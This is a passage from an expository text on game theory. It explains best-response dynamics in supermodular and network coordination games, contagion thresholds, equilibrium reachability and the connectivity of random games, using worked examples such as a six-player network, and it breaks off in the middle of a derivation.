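A bound that depends on the start can be much tighter. Olszewski (2021), in *On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices*, gives the example of two managers who choose effort levels $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. The team produces $\min\{x_1, x_2\}$, and each manager gets this output minus $c$ times their own effort, where $c$ is between 0 and 1. Each manager's best response is to match the other, so every pair of equal efforts is an equilibrium, and Milgrom and Roberts's bounds allow anything from 0 to 1. But if the managers start at 0.3 and 0.5, their efforts stay between those two levels. If they respond simultaneously,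 they swap levels forever. If they take turns, whoever moves first copies the other, and play stops at 0.3 or 0.5.

Olszewski derives bounds like these for players who all respond at once. Neary studies players who move one at a time and identifies the exact lowest and highest equilibria they can reach.

### Six players on a network

Neary's example has six players, whose neighbours are the players next to them on this network:

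```
1 --- 6 --- 2 --- 4 --- 5
            |
            3
```

Each player chooses $a$ or $b$, where $b$ is the higher action, and must use the same action with all their neighbours. A player gets 0.6 for each neighbour they match on $a$, 0.4 for each neighbour they match on $b$, and nothing for a mismatch. A player therefore strictly prefers $b$ if more than 60% of their neighbours play $b$, and strictly prefers $a$ otherwise.

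Players 1, 3 and 5 have one neighbour each and want to copy that neighbour. Players 4 and 6 have two neighbours and want to play $b$ only if both neighbours do. Player 2 has three neighbours and wants to play $b$ if at least two of them do.

In equilibrium, player 1 must match player 6, player 3 must match player 2, and player 5 must match player 4. If player 2 plays $a$, players 4 and 6 must too, so everyone plays $a$. If player 2 plays $b$, so does player 3, and player 2 then needs only one more neighbour on $b$, which can be player 4, player 6 or both. Listing the actions of players 1 to 6 in order, the four equilibria are

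- *aaaaaa*, where everyone plays $a$;
- *abbbba*, where only players 1 and 6 play $a$;
- *bbbaab*, where only players 4 and 5 play $a$;
- *bbbbbb*, where everyone plays $b$.

The equilibria *abbbba* and *bbbaab* are incomparable. Taking the lower of each player's two actions gives *abbaaa*, which is not an equilibrium because player 2 has only one neighbour on $b$ and wants to switch to $a$. Player 3 then switches too, which gives *aaaaaa*, the highest equilibrium below both of the original two.

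### Contagion up and contagion down

Neary's method uses two restricted versions of best-response dynamics. Under *contagion up*, players may switch from $a$ to $b$ when $b$ is their best response, but may not switch back. Starting from profile $x$, the process ends at $U(x)$, when nobody on $a$ wants to switch. *Contagion down* allows only best-response switches from $b$ to $a$, and ends at $D(x)$. Neary uses both processes as tools for analysing unrestricted best responses, not as realistic descriptions of behaviour. In the proofs that follow, each player has two actions and a unique best response to whatever the others do.

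Each process takes at most $n$ moves, because each of the $n$ players can switch only once. The order of moves doesn't affect where the process ends. If two orders of contagion up ended at different profiles, some player would switch to $b$ under one order but not under the other. When the first such player switches under that order, everyone already on $b$ also ends up on $b$ under the other order. The player would therefore want to switch at the end of the other order too, which contradicts its having ended. The argument for contagion down is the same with the actions reversed.

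Starting higher can't make contagion up end lower. If $x \le y$, then everyone who switches to $b$ when starting from $x$ either already plays $b$ in $y$ or also switches to $b$ when starting from $y$. So $U(x) \le U(y)$, and similarly $D(x) \le D(y)$. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when neither $U$ nor $D$ changes it.

$U(x)$ need not be an equilibrium, because some players on $b$ may want to switch to $a$. But if we run contagion down and then contagion up, we always end at an equilibrium, $U(D(x))$. After contagion down, nobody on $b$ wants to leave it. This remains true during contagion up, because players switch to $b$ only if they want to play it, and each switch makes $b$ more attractive to the others. When contagion up ends, nobody on $a$ wants to leave it either. The same argument with the directions reversed shows that $D(U(x))$ is also an equilibrium.

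Players can therefore reach an equilibrium from any profile in at most $2n$ best responses, so these games are weakly acyclic under best response.

### The lowest and highest equilibria within reach

Neary proves that $U(D(x))$ is the lowest equilibrium that players can reach from $x$ by best-responding one at a time in any order, and that $D(U(x))$ is the highest.

We first show that no best-response path from $x$ goes below $D(x)$. Every player who plays $b$ at $D(x)$ wants to keep playing it. These players also want to play $b$ at any profile at or above $D(x)$, because the others' actions are at least as high. They all play $b$ at $x$, so they never switch, and the path stays at or above $D(x)$. By the same reasoning, no path from $x$ goes above $U(x)$.

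Any equilibrium $e$ that players can reach from $x$ therefore satisfies $D(x) \le e \le U(x)$. Contagion in either direction leaves $e$ unchanged because it is an equilibrium, so applying $U$ to $D(x) \le e$ gives $U(D(x)) \le e$, and applying $D$ to $e \le U(x)$ gives $e \le D(U(x))$. Players can reach $U(D(x))$ by contagion down and then up, and $D(U(x))$ by contagion up and then down, so these are the lowest and highest equilibria in the reachable set $R(x)$.

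Arditti, Como and colleagues (2021) had already proved this for two-action games in *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks*, which Neary doesn't cite. Neary's further results concern the whole interval of equilibria from $U(D(x))$ to $D(U(x))$, which Neary calls the equilibrium envelope of $x$.

If the two ends of the interval coincide, players reach the same equilibrium whatever order they move in. This happens, for example, when players are at an equilibrium $e$ and payoffs change to make higher actions more attractive. No player at $e$ wants to switch to a lower action, so contagion down leaves $e$ unchanged, and contagion up leads to an equilibrium $U(e)$ of the new game. Contagion down doesn't change $U(e)$ either, so $U(e)$ is both ends of the interval. In the six-player game, suppose everyone is at *abbbba* and the payoffs for matching change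 to 0.45 on $a$ and 0.55 on $b$. Player 6 now switches to $b$ because one neighbour out of two playing $b$ is enough, and player 1 follows. In the classical version of this result, given by Vives and Vravosinos, best responses lead to an equilibrium at least as high as the old one.

### An equilibrium inside the interval but out of reach

Suppose the six players start at *ababbb*, where only players 1 and 3 play $a$. In contagion down, player 6, whose neighbour 1 plays $a$, switches to $a$ first. Player 2 then has only one neighbour on $b$ and switches, followed by players 4 and 5, giving *aaaaaa*. In contagion up, players 1 and 3 switch to $b$, giving *bbbbbb*. Both are equilibria, so they are the two ends of the interval, which contains all four equilibria.

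Only three of the equilibria are reachable. At the start, players 1 and 3 want to switch to $b$ and player 6 wants to switch to $a$, and what happens next depends on which of them moves first.

- If player 1 moves, player 6 no longer wants to switch. Only player 3 does, and play ends at *bbbbbb*.
- If player 3 moves, players 1 and 6 still want to switch. Play ends at *bbbbbb* if player 1 moves next and at *abbbba* if player 6 does.
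- If player 6 moves, player 1 no longer wants to switch, but players 2 and 3 do. If player 3 moves next, play ends at *abbbba*. If player 2 does, players 4 and 5 follow and play ends at *aaaaaa*.

If each player who wants to switch is equally likely to move next, play ends at *bbbbbb* with probability one half, at *abbbba* with probability one third and at *aaaaaa* with probability one sixth. It never ends at *bbbaab*. We can also see why without listing the paths:

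1. To reach *bbbaab*, players 4 and 5 must both switch from $b$ to $a$. Player 5 wants to switch only after player 4 has, so player 4 must go first.
2. While player 5 is on $b$, player 4 wants to switch only if player 2 is on $a$. So player 2 must switch to $a$ before player 4 does.
3. Player 2 wants to switch to $a$ only if at most one of their neighbours is on $b$. Player 4 still is, so players 3 and 6 must both be on $a$.
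4. Once player 2 is on $a$, players 3 and 6 have no reason to return to $b$. Player 3 copies player 2, and player 6 wants $b$ only if players 1 and 2 both play it.
5. Player 2 therefore never again has more than one neighbour on $b$ and never returns to $b$. But player 2 plays $b$ in *bbbaab*.

The game has an exact potential, but the potential doesn't explain why players can't reach *bbbaab*. It counts each pair of neighbours once, adding 0.6 if they match on $a$ and 0.4 if they match on $b$. The potential is 1.2 at the start and 1.8 at both *abbbba* and *bbbaab*, although players can reach only *abbbba*.

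The interval doesn't determine which equilibria inside it are reachable either. If only players 4 and 6 play $b$ at the start, the interval again contains all four equilibria, but this time players can reach them all. To reach *bbbaab*, for example, players 2, 3 and 1 switch to $b$ in that order. Player 4, whose neighbour 5 has played $a$ throughout, then switches to $a$.

This second starting profile comes from a general construction. For any two equilibria $e \le e'$, Neary shows how to find a start whose interval runs exactly from $e$ to $e'$. The construction begins at $e'$ and considers in turn each player who plays $b$ in $e'$ and $a$ in $e$. It lowers that player to $a$ if contagion up would still lead back to $e'$, and otherwise leaves them on $b$. Contagion up leads from the resulting profile $z$ to $e'$, so it remains to show that contagion down leads from $z$ to $e$.

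Contagion down can't go below $e$, because $z$ is at least as high as $e$. Suppose it stopped above $e$. Then some player who plays $a$ in $e$ would still want to play $b$ at the stopping point, and also at $z$, where the others' actions are at least as high. If we lowered this player to $a$ at $z$, contagion up could start by switching them back to $b$, and it would then lead to $e'$. Contagion up would also have led to $e'$ if we had lowered the player when we first considered them, because the others' actions were at least as high then. But then we would have lowered them, and they would not be playing $b$ at $z$.

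Neary also shows that every equilibrium strictly inside the interval is incomparable with the starting profile. Suppose an equilibrium $e$ in the interval satisfies $x \le e$. Applying contagion up to both sides gives $U(x) \le U(e) = e$. Since $e$ is in the interval, we also have $e \le D(U(x)) \le U(x)$. These three profiles are therefore equal, so $e$ is the top of the interval. Similarly, if $e \le x$, then $e$ is the bottom.

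To reach an equilibrium strictly inside the interval, some players must therefore go up and others down. On the way from *ababbb* to *abbbba*, player 3 goes up and player 6 goes down. Such paths can be very long, even though players can reach each end of the interval in at most $2n$ moves. In *Asynchronous simulation of Boolean networks by monotone Boolean networks*, Melliti, Regnault and colleagues (2016) study networks of on-off switches that correspond to two-action supermodular games where indifferent players stay put. For every even $n$, they construct a network of $n$ switches in which every path from a particular start to a particular reachable resting point takes at least $2^{n/2}$ updates, which is more than a million for 40 switches.

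### The interval can only shrink

As play goes on, the bottom of the interval can rise and the top can fall, but never the reverse. Neary proves this for any revision order, including those where several players move at once.

Suppose some players respond simultaneously to $x$ and reach a profile $y$. Everyone on $b$ in $D(x)$ wants to play $b$ at $x$ and so stays on $b$, which gives $D(x) \le y$. Applying contagion down to both sides gives $D(x) \le D(y)$, because a second round of contagion down doesn't change $D(x)$. Applying contagion up then gives $U(D(x)) \le U(D(y))$, so the bottom of the interval has not fallen, and by the same argument the top has not risen.

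One player's move can change only one end. If a player switches to $b$, the top stays the same, because contagion up would have included this switch anyway. At *ababbb*, the bottom rises from *aaaaaa* to *abbbba* if player 3 switches to $b$. If player 6 switches to $a$ instead, the top falls from *bbbbbb* to *abbbba*.

Neary measures the width of the interval by the number of players whose actions differ between its two ends. Every change in the interval reduces this number by at least one, so the interval can change at most $n$ times, even if the players never stop changing their actions. When the three drivers cycle, for example, the interval always contains both of their equilibria.

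If all six players on the network respond simultaneously from *ababbb*, they move to *bbbbba*, then to *abbbbb*, and keep alternating between those two profiles forever. Players 1 and 6 keep copying each other's last action, while the others stay on $b$. The first move raises the bottom of the interval to *abbbba*, and the interval then stays the same. Olszewski's method, which uses the lowest and highest actions each player keeps returning to, gives the same bounds in this example.

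The interval limits where simultaneous moves can lead, but such moves can reach equilibria inside it that single moves can't. From *ababbb*, players can reach *bbbaab* in four steps if two of them respond at once each time:

| Players who respond | Their new actions | New profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 6 | 1 to $b$, 6 to $a$ | *bbabba* |
| 2 and 3 | 2 to $a$, 3 to $b$ | *babbba* |
| 2 and 4 | 2 to $b$, 4 to $a$ | *bbbaba* |
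| 5 and 6 | 5 to $a$, 6 to $b$ | *bbbaab* |

In the second step, player 3 switches to $b$ just as player 2 leaves it. Player 2 now has two neighbours on $b$ and wants to switch back, which could not happen when players moved one at a time.

### Ties and more than two actions

When some players are indifferent, the equilibria they can reach depend on whether they can switch between equally good actions, as in the stag hunt with worthless hares. Arditti and colleagues find the lowest and highest reachable equilibria in both cases. If only strict improvements are allowed, their formulas are the same as Neary's. If such switches are also allowed, the first of the two processes must include them, so that indifferent players go as far up or down as they can, but the second needs only strict improvements. If play starts at an equilibrium, the first process is enough, because it either ends at another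 equilibrium or leaves play where it is.

Neary proves the results only for players with two actions, but states that all except one also hold for more actions, as long as each player's actions can all be ranked from low to high and best responses are unique. One of the results that still hold needs a mild qualification. The proof for the lowest and highest reachable equilibria changes little. After contagion down, every player's best response is at least as high as their current action. Best responses never fall when others' actions rise, so no path from the start goes below the profile that contagion down reaches.

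The exception is the construction of a start whose interval runs between two given equilibria. Its proof assumes that there is only one way to lower a player from $b$. It is an open question whether such a start always exists when players have more than two actions.

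## How far can a new convention spread through a network by best responses alone?

Suppose everyone in a network follows an old convention, and then a small group adopts a new one. The group's neighbours may then want to switch, and then their own neighbours, and so on. Morris (2000) asks in *Contagion* when a finite group can convert an infinite network this way.

Each player uses the same action with all their neighbours. A player earns $a$ for each neighbour they match on the old action, $b$ for each neighbour they match on the new one, and nothing for a mismatch. If a share $p$ of a player's neighbours use the new action, the player strictly prefers it when $bp > a(1-p)$, which means

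$$p > q = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

We call $q$ the *threshold share*. It is below one half exactly when the new convention gives a higher payoff per match than the old one. In the stag hunt, a hunter who plays with several neighbours prefers to hunt stag if more than three quarters of them do, and hare if more than one quarter hunt hare.

### The contagion threshold

A network's *contagion threshold* is the value of $q$ below which some finite group can convert everyone and above which no finite group can. Morris assumes a connected network with a limit on how many neighbours a player can have.

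On an infinite line, the contagion threshold is $\tfrac12$. If $q$ is below $\tfrac12$, two adjacent players who adopt the new action both want to keep it, because half of each player's neighbours use it. The players on either side of the pair switch for the same reason, and then the next players along the line do too.

On a square grid where everyone has four neighbours, the contagion threshold is only $\tfrac14$. If $q$ is below $\tfrac14$, a player will switch when just one neighbour has adopted the new action, so two adjacent adopters can convert everyone. If $q$ is $\tfrac14$ or more, a player needs at least two such neighbours. If we draw a rectangle around the initial group, each player outside it has at most one neighbour inside, so none of them is ever the first to switch.

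If diagonal neighbours count too, everyone has eight neighbours, and a player just outside the rectangle can have three of them inside it. This raises the contagion threshold to $\tfrac38$. A three-by-three block of adopters is then enough to start the spread. The player facing the middle of a side has three neighbours in the block and switches. The players on either side of that player then have two neighbours in the block and one who has just switched, so they switch too. The block grows one layer at a time.

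More neighbours do not always help a convention spread. In an infinite tree where everyone has $d$ neighbours, each player outside the part that connects the initial group has only one neighbour nearer to it, so the contagion threshold is $1/d$, which falls as $d$ grows.

| Network | Neighbours per player | Contagion threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 1/2 |
| Square grid | 4 | 1/4 |
| Square grid with diagonals | 8 | 3/8 |
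| Tree | $d$ | $1/d$ |

Morris proves that no network has a contagion threshold above one half. We can see why by counting *mixed links*, which join a player on the new action to a player on the old one. If $q$ is at least $\tfrac12$, players switch to the new action only when more than half of their neighbours already use it. Each switch therefore removes more mixed links than it creates. Ten initial adopters with four neighbours each have at most 40 mixed links, so at most 40 other players can ever switch. This count assumes that nobody switches back, but allowing that can't help the new action spread, because every player who adopts it on some best-response path also adopts it when nobody can switch back.

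So a finite group can convert an infinite network by best responses only if the new convention has at least as high a payoff per match as the old one. The convention that spreads can still be worse for everyone. Stag has a threshold share of $\tfrac34$, so it can't spread from a finite group on any network, although everyone would be better off hunting stag. Hare has a threshold share of $\tfrac14$, so two hare hunters on a line of stag hunters can convert them all. Random mistakes can also spread a convention, but this section covers only best responses.

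### Groups that block the spread

Morris measures how tightly knit a group is by its *cohesion*, the smallest share of neighbours that any member has inside the group. If the initial adopters are all outside a group with cohesion of at least $1-q$, the new action never spreads into the group. The first member to switch would need more than a share $q$ of their neighbours to be playing the new action, but at most a share $q$ are outside the group.

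Only such groups can stop the spread. When nobody else wants to adopt the new action, each player still playing the old action has at most a share $q$ of their neighbours playing the new one. At least a share $1-q$ of their neighbours therefore also play the old action, so these players form a group with cohesion of at least $1-q$.

In the six-player network of the previous section, players 4 and 5 form a group with cohesion $\tfrac12$, because one of player 4's two neighbours is outside it. The threshold share for $b$ is 0.6, so a cohesion of 0.4 is enough to block $b$, and the pair can keep playing $a$ in the equilibrium *bbbaab*. After the payoffs change to 0.45 and 0.55, blocking $b$ takes a cohesion of 0.55, so the pair no longer keeps playing $a$.

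### More than two conventions

*Coordination Games on Directed Graphs* (Apt, Simon and Wojtczak, 2016) gives the example of countries that each choose one of several trade treaties. Some countries can't join some treaties, for instance because of their location. A country's payoff is the share of its imports that comes from countries in the same treaty. Influence can be unequal, since a small country may import most of its goods from a large one that imports almost nothing from it.

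In the general model, each player picks a colour from their own list. An arrow from player $j$ to player $i$ means that $i$ wants to match $j$, and the arrow's weight is what $i$ earns when they match. Players may also get a fixed *bonus* for choosing a particular colour. Unless stated otherwise, all weights are 1 and there are no bonuses.

If influence is mutual and equal, we can replace each pair of arrows with an undirected link. The number of links whose ends have the same colour is then an exact potential for the game. A player who gains by switching raises this number by at least one, so an improving path can have no more moves than there are links.

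With one-way influence, paths can run forever. Suppose three players sit in a circle, and player 2 wants to match player 1, player 3 wants to match player 2, and player 1 wants to match player 3. They start at $(a, b, b)$ and move in the repeating order 2, 1, 3:

$$(a,b,b) \to (a,a,b) \to (b,a,b) \to (b,a,a) \to (b,b,a) \to (a,b,a) \to (a,b,b).$$

Every move is a best response, but the players return to where they started. An equilibrium is always one move away, because two players share a colour and the third could switch to it. *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs* (Apt, Simon and Wojtczak, 2019) shows that the same can happen in a circle of any larger size.

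They also show that $n$ players in a circle can reach an equilibrium from any start in at most $2n-1$ moves if they take turns in the direction of the arrows. After the first $n-1$ turns, only player $n$ may still want to switch. If player $n$ adopts the colour of the player before them, the next player may want to copy it, and so on. Only this colour spreads from then on, and it stops when it reaches a player who already has it or can't choose it.

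For several kinds of network, Apt and colleagues prove that some improving path of limited length leads to an equilibrium from every start:

| Network | Moves needed, at most |
|---|---|
| No directed cycles | $n-1$ |
| One circle | $2n-1$ |
| One circle with any weights, and bonuses for two players | $3n$ |
| One circle with any bonuses, and two weights other than 1 | $4n-1$ |
| Chain of $m$ circles of $v$ players, each sharing one player with the next | $3vm^3$ |
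| Any network, if there are only two colours | $2n$ |

With two colours, the path consists of contagion towards one colour followed by contagion towards the other. If the network has no directed cycles, every improving path ends, because players whom nobody influences settle first, then players whom only they influence, and so on.

### Matching games with no equilibrium

With three colours, an equilibrium may not exist, even though every player wants to match someone. Simon and Wojtczak (2016), in *Efficient Local Search in Coordination Games on Graphs*, give an example with three players in a circle. Each player gets 2 for matching the player before them and a bonus of 1 for choosing their favourite colour.

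| | Favourite colour | Other colour | Wants to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | $a$ | $b$ | Player 3 |
| **Player 2** | $c$ | $a$ | Player 1 |
| **Player 3** | $b$ | $c$ | Player 2 |

Player 2 can match player 1 only on $a$, which is player 1's favourite. So player 2 chooses $a$ if player 1 does, and otherwise chooses their own favourite. The same is true around the circle, with each player wanting their favourite exactly when the player before them doesn't choose theirs. Three players can't all satisfy this, because the choices would have to alternate around an odd number of players. Although the payoffs reward matching, the players are in the same position as those in Jordan's game, who each want to do the opposite of someone else.

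This triangle can also make existing equilibria unreachable. Apt and colleagues embed one like it in a network of twelve players who can all choose the same three colours. The game has three equilibria in which everyone has the same colour. But from one starting profile, the nine players outside the triangle do so well that they never want to switch, whatever the three players in it do. Their colours act as fixed bonuses for those three, who keep switching forever. Even if groups can switch together, the players can't reach an equilibrium as long as every member of a group has to gain from the switch.

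Deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium is NP-complete. We can quickly check whether a given profile is an equilibrium, but unless P = NP, no method can quickly decide for every such game whether one exists. Apt and colleagues prove this by turning logical formulas into games. Each clause of a formula requires at least one of three statements to hold, such as "$x_1$ is true" or "$x_2$ is false". In the game, each variable becomes a player who chooses between the colours "true" and "false", and each clause becomes a triangle without an equilibrium.

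Each player in a triangle represents one of the clause's three statements and gets 4 for matching the variable's player on the colour that makes the statement hold, which is more than they can get any other way. If the statement holds, this player stops switching and the other two can settle. If none of the statements holds, the triangle cycles as before. The game has an equilibrium exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies every clause, and deciding whether such a choice exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

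The result doesn't depend on weights or bonuses. We can replace an arrow of weight 4 with four extra players. Each of them copies the player at the arrow's start, and the player at the arrow's end wants to match each of them.

### When some players want to differ

People may also want to differ from some of their neighbours, as buyers of snob goods do. *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* studies networks with both kinds of influence. Each player $i$ chooses $x_i = +1$ or $x_i = -1$ and gets

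$$u_i(x) = h_i x_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_i x_j.$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ is positive if $i$ wants to match $j$ and negative if $i$ wants to differ from $j$. The number $h_i$ is player $i$'s own bias towards $+1$. These games include matching pennies, so an equilibrium may not exist.

The paper defines four properties of a set of profiles:

- it is *reachable* from a profile if some best-response path leads from there into the set;
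- it is *globally reachable* if it is reachable from every profile;
- it is *invariant* if no best-response path leaves it;
- it is *globally stable* if it is both globally reachable and invariant.

Since the paper's best-response paths allow a player to switch between tied best responses, a single profile is invariant only if it is a strict equilibrium. If a randomly chosen player responds at each step, play enters a globally stable set with probability 1 and stays there.

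If any two players put the same weight on each other, the game has an exact potential, and some set of equilibria is globally stable. This set includes every profile that maximizes the potential. If no weight is negative, the game is supermodular, and the set of all equilibria is globally reachable. The set of all equilibria need not be invariant, because an indifferent player may leave an equilibrium and give others a reason to move.

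The set of all equilibria is also globally reachable if the players form two hostile camps, where nobody wants to differ from a member of their own camp or match a member of the other. Reversing the order of one camp's actions makes the game supermodular, as it does for Cournot's two spring owners. Consensus in the reversed game means the camps choose opposite actions in the original.

Other networks may have a core of players who want to match one another, surrounded by outsiders with any mixture of influences. If nobody has a bias, two conditions guarantee an equilibrium where all core members choose the same action. First, each core member must put at least as much total weight on the core as on the outsiders, ignoring signs. This is Morris's cohesion with a required share of one half. Second, the outsiders must have an equilibrium among themselves when the core sticks to that action.

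This doesn't ensure that players can reach such an equilibrium. In one of the paper's examples, seven core players want to match one another and an eighth player is an outsider. In every equilibrium, the core players all choose the same action and the outsider chooses the opposite. But the core contains two groups of three whose members pay attention only to their own group. If one group starts at $+1$ and the other at $-1$, neither ever changes, and the seventh core player and the outsider keep switching forever.

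To rule this out, the paper requires the core to be *indecomposable*, meaning that however the core is split into two camps, some member puts more weight on the other camp than on their own camp and the outsiders combined. This member wants to change sides whatever the outsiders do, so the core can always reach agreement. If every core member also puts strictly more weight on the core than on the outsiders, the core stays in agreement while the outsiders adjust. The set of equilibria where the core agrees is then globally reachable if the outsiders can always reach an equilibrium among themselves once the core has agreed. This set contains a globally stable set if the outsiders also have one, which they do when every two outsiders put equal weight on each other.

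For example, suppose five friends want to match one another and also a sixth player, who wants to differ from all of them. All weights have size 1. If the friends split two against three, each of the two has one friend on their own side and three on the other, so they want to switch even if the sixth player is on their side. A friend who is alone wants to switch too, so the core is indecomposable. If players move in random order, the friends eventually agree and the sixth player does the opposite, after which nobody wants to change.

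### How quickly players share the work

In Bervoets and Faure's effort-sharing game, people do less when their neighbours do more. If person $i$'s neighbours make a total effort of $s_i$, that person's best response is $1 - \delta s_i$, or 0 if that is negative. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, study how long people take to settle if a randomly chosen person responds at each step.

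With two neighbours and $\delta$ below 1, the only equilibrium is for both to provide $1/(1+\delta)$. If one provides too much, the other responds with too little, and each response multiplies the size of the error by $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.5$, ten responses reduce the error about a thousandfold. At $\delta = 0.99$, it takes about 69 responses to halve it. At $\delta = 1$, as we saw earlier, they settle at once.

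In larger networks, the speed near an equilibrium depends on the *active* people, who provide some effort. Write a matrix with a 1 for each pair of active neighbours and 0 elsewhere, and let $\lambda$ be its lowest eigenvalue, which is zero or negative. Its size measures how strongly errors build up as neighbours respond to one another. Suppose that every inactive person would strictly prefer to stay inactive after any small change. Misiak and Dziubiński prove that the equilibrium is then stable if $\delta|\lambda| < 1$ and unstable otherwise. If it is stable and play starts close enough, the distance to it after $t$ steps with $n$ people eventually shrinks at least as fast as

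$$\left(1 - \frac{1-\delta|\lambda|}{n}\right)^t.$$

Convergence can therefore be very slow when $\delta|\lambda|$ is just below 1. It can also be slow just above 1, because play that comes close to the unstable equilibrium takes a long time to move away. On a line of four people, for example, the equilibrium where everyone is active becomes unstable at $\delta \approx 0.618$. In a simulation at $\delta = 0.62$, play stayed near it for many rounds before one person stopped providing effort.

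The eigenvalues of the whole network don't determine how long convergence takes. A star with one centre and four outer people has the same eigenvalues as a circle of four plus an isolated fifth person. In simulations, convergence was very slow near $\delta = 0.5$ in the circle but not in the star. In the star, the centre provides no effort once $\delta$ exceeds $0.25$, so the outer people have no active neighbours and each provide 1 as soon as they respond.

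Play can also seem to settle and then change course, which Misiak and Dziubiński call a *reshuffle*. Suppose five people are on a line with $\delta = 0.99$, and the middle person is inactive while the pair on each side shares the work. The middle person stays inactive as long as their two neighbours provide at least $1/0.99 \approx 1.01$ in total. But each pair is slowly approaching an equal split, where each person provides about 0.5025, so the two neighbours' total is approaching 1.005, which is too little to keep the middle person inactive.

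Once the total falls below 1.01, the middle person starts to provide a little effort. Their neighbours then provide less, which gives the middle person a reason to provide more. Play ends with the first, third and fifth person each providing 1 and the other two providing nothing. A simulation that stops when changes become small could wrongly return the two equal splits as the final outcome.

Whether play converges slowly depends on the order of moves. In 10,000 simulated runs with five people, about 21% converged slowly, while others settled quickly. Misiak and Dziubiński prove that, with a probability of at least 8%, the delay before the last change in who is active grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches 1. In larger networks, one such change can set off another, and this can happen any number of times before play settles, depending on the network.

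## In a typical game, can every equilibrium be reached from everywhere?

Johnston and colleagues call a game *connected* if it has an equilibrium and best-response paths lead from every profile that isn't an equilibrium to every one that is. The stag hunt is connected because players can reach both equilibria from either mismatched profile. The games with three drivers on roads A and B and with six players on a network aren't connected, because players can't reach some of the equilibria from some starts. We can draw games at random to find out which kind is more common.

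### Drawing a game at random

In a random game, the numbers of players and actions are fixed, and every payoff is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties between payoffs then have probability zero. The best-response graph depends only on which payoffs are larger, so it doesn't matter which continuous distribution we use. If we count games by how the players rank their actions, the probability that a random game has some property is also the share of all games that have it.

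With two players and two actions each, a player has one best response to each of the other's actions, and both actions are equally likely to be best. The graph is therefore determined by four fair coin tosses, so there are 16 equally likely graphs. Two are cycles without an equilibrium, as in matching pennies. Two have two equilibria, as in the stag hunt, and the other twelve have one. All 14 graphs with an equilibrium are connected, so players can reach every equilibrium from any action profile that isn't an equilibrium.

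In a game with $n$ players and $k$ actions each, a given profile is an equilibrium with probability $1/k^n$, because all $n$ players must be using the best of their $k$ actions. There are $k^n$ profiles, so the average number of equilibria is exactly one, whatever the size of the game. Heinrich and colleagues credit Rinott and Scarsini with showing that in large games the number of equilibria follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. About 37% of large games therefore have no equilibrium, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have three or more. A game without an equilibrium can't be connected, so the question is what share of the remaining 63% are connected.

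### Many players

Johnston and colleagues prove that, among games with an equilibrium, the share that are connected tends to 1 as the number of players $n$ grows. The share that are not connected is at most $e^{-cn}$ for some positive constant $c$, as long as no player has more than a small multiple of $\sqrt{n/\log n}$ actions.

In a game with $n$ players and $k$ actions each, a *line* is a set of $k$ profiles that differ only in one player's action. Each profile lies on $n$ lines, one for each player. On each line, arrows lead from every other profile to the one in which that player plays a best response. If 100 players have two actions each, a typical profile has about 50 arrows leading in and 50 leading out, so it can reach, and be reached from, a huge number of others. The proof shows that in almost all games, all these typical profiles can reach one another.

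The unusual profiles still have to be linked to this large group. A profile that isn't an equilibrium has at least one arrow leading out, and this is nearly always enough for play to reach the group. An equilibrium is the best response on every line through it, so it has $n(k-1)$ arrows leading in, and play can nearly always reach it from the group along one of these.

Other profiles can be harder to reach. If a profile wins only one line, all its arrows come from the $k-1$ other profiles on that line, and perhaps no arrow leads to any of those. The average number of profiles cut off in this way is $n r^{n-1}$, where

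$$r = \frac{(k-1)^k}{k^{k-1}}.$$

The value of $r$ is 1/2 for two actions, 8/9 for three and 81/64 for four. Such profiles therefore become vanishingly rare with two or three actions and very numerous with four or more. Players in a typical large game can reach every equilibrium, but if they have four or more actions each, they can't reach every profile that has an arrow leading in.

### Why potential games are so rare

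A potential game can't contain a cycle of improving moves, but a connected game can contain any number of cycles as long as players can leave each one. Large random games almost always contain cycles.

Suppose ten players have two actions each. If we fix the actions of all but two players, those two face a small game with 16 possible graphs. Two of these graphs are cycles, so the probability that the game has no cycle is 7/8. Divide the ten players into five pairs. Each pair has 256 such games, one for each combination of the other eight players' actions, so there are 1,280 in total. These games are independent because they involve different comparisons between payoffs, so the probability that none of them has a cycle is $(7/8)^{1280}$, less than 1 in $10^{74}$.

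With more than two actions, such a small game still has a best-response cycle with probability at least 1/8. Johnston and colleagues conclude that at most a fraction $e^{-cn2^n}$ of games with an equilibrium have no best-response cycles, for some positive $c$. Potential games are a subset of the games without these cycles. Supermodular games with two actions per player are just as rare, because matching pennies is not supermodular under any ordering of the actions.

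This limits what we can learn from random games about the games people face. The result extends to any class that makes up at least a fixed share of games with an equilibrium. For example, nearly all large games with exactly three equilibria are connected. But it need not hold in classes that make up a vanishing share, such as potential games and supermodular games with two actions. The drivers' game and the game on the six-player network belong to these classes. We should therefore expect a large game to be connected if all we know is that it has an equilibrium, but once we know that the players are choosing roads or adopting a technology, we need the results for those games.

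The result changes how we should read Hart and Mas-Colell's proof that no simple uncoupled rule finds a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. Best response with inertia is such a rule, and it leads to an equilibrium in every connected game. Games where it fails exist for any number of players from three upwards, but they are a tiny minority when there are many players. Johnston and colleagues compare this to the simplex algorithm for linear optimisation, which is slow on specially constructed problems but usually fast in practice. They do not estimate how long players take to reach an equilibrium.

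### Many actions: tracing paths backwards

The argument for many players fails when there are only a few players with very many actions. In most profiles, no player is then playing a best response, so no arrows lead in. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, prove that the connected share tends to about 0.9868 for three players and 0.99998 for four as the number of actions grows.

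We can derive the figure for three players by starting at an equilibrium and tracing the arrows backwards.

1. The equilibrium wins three lines, so players can reach it directly from any of the other $k-1$ profiles on each line.
2. Each of those profiles lies on two further lines and wins each of them with probability $1/k$. A line that leads to the equilibrium therefore brings in $2(k-1)$ candidates for further lines. When $k$ is large, the number of these that actually lead there follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2.
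3. Each new line brings in further lines in the same way, like a family tree in which everyone has two children on average. The tree may still die out, because a line brings in no further lines with probability $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$.

Let $\eta$ be the probability that the tree growing from one line dies out. This happens if the trees growing from all its offspring die out, which for a Poisson number of offspring with mean 2 gives

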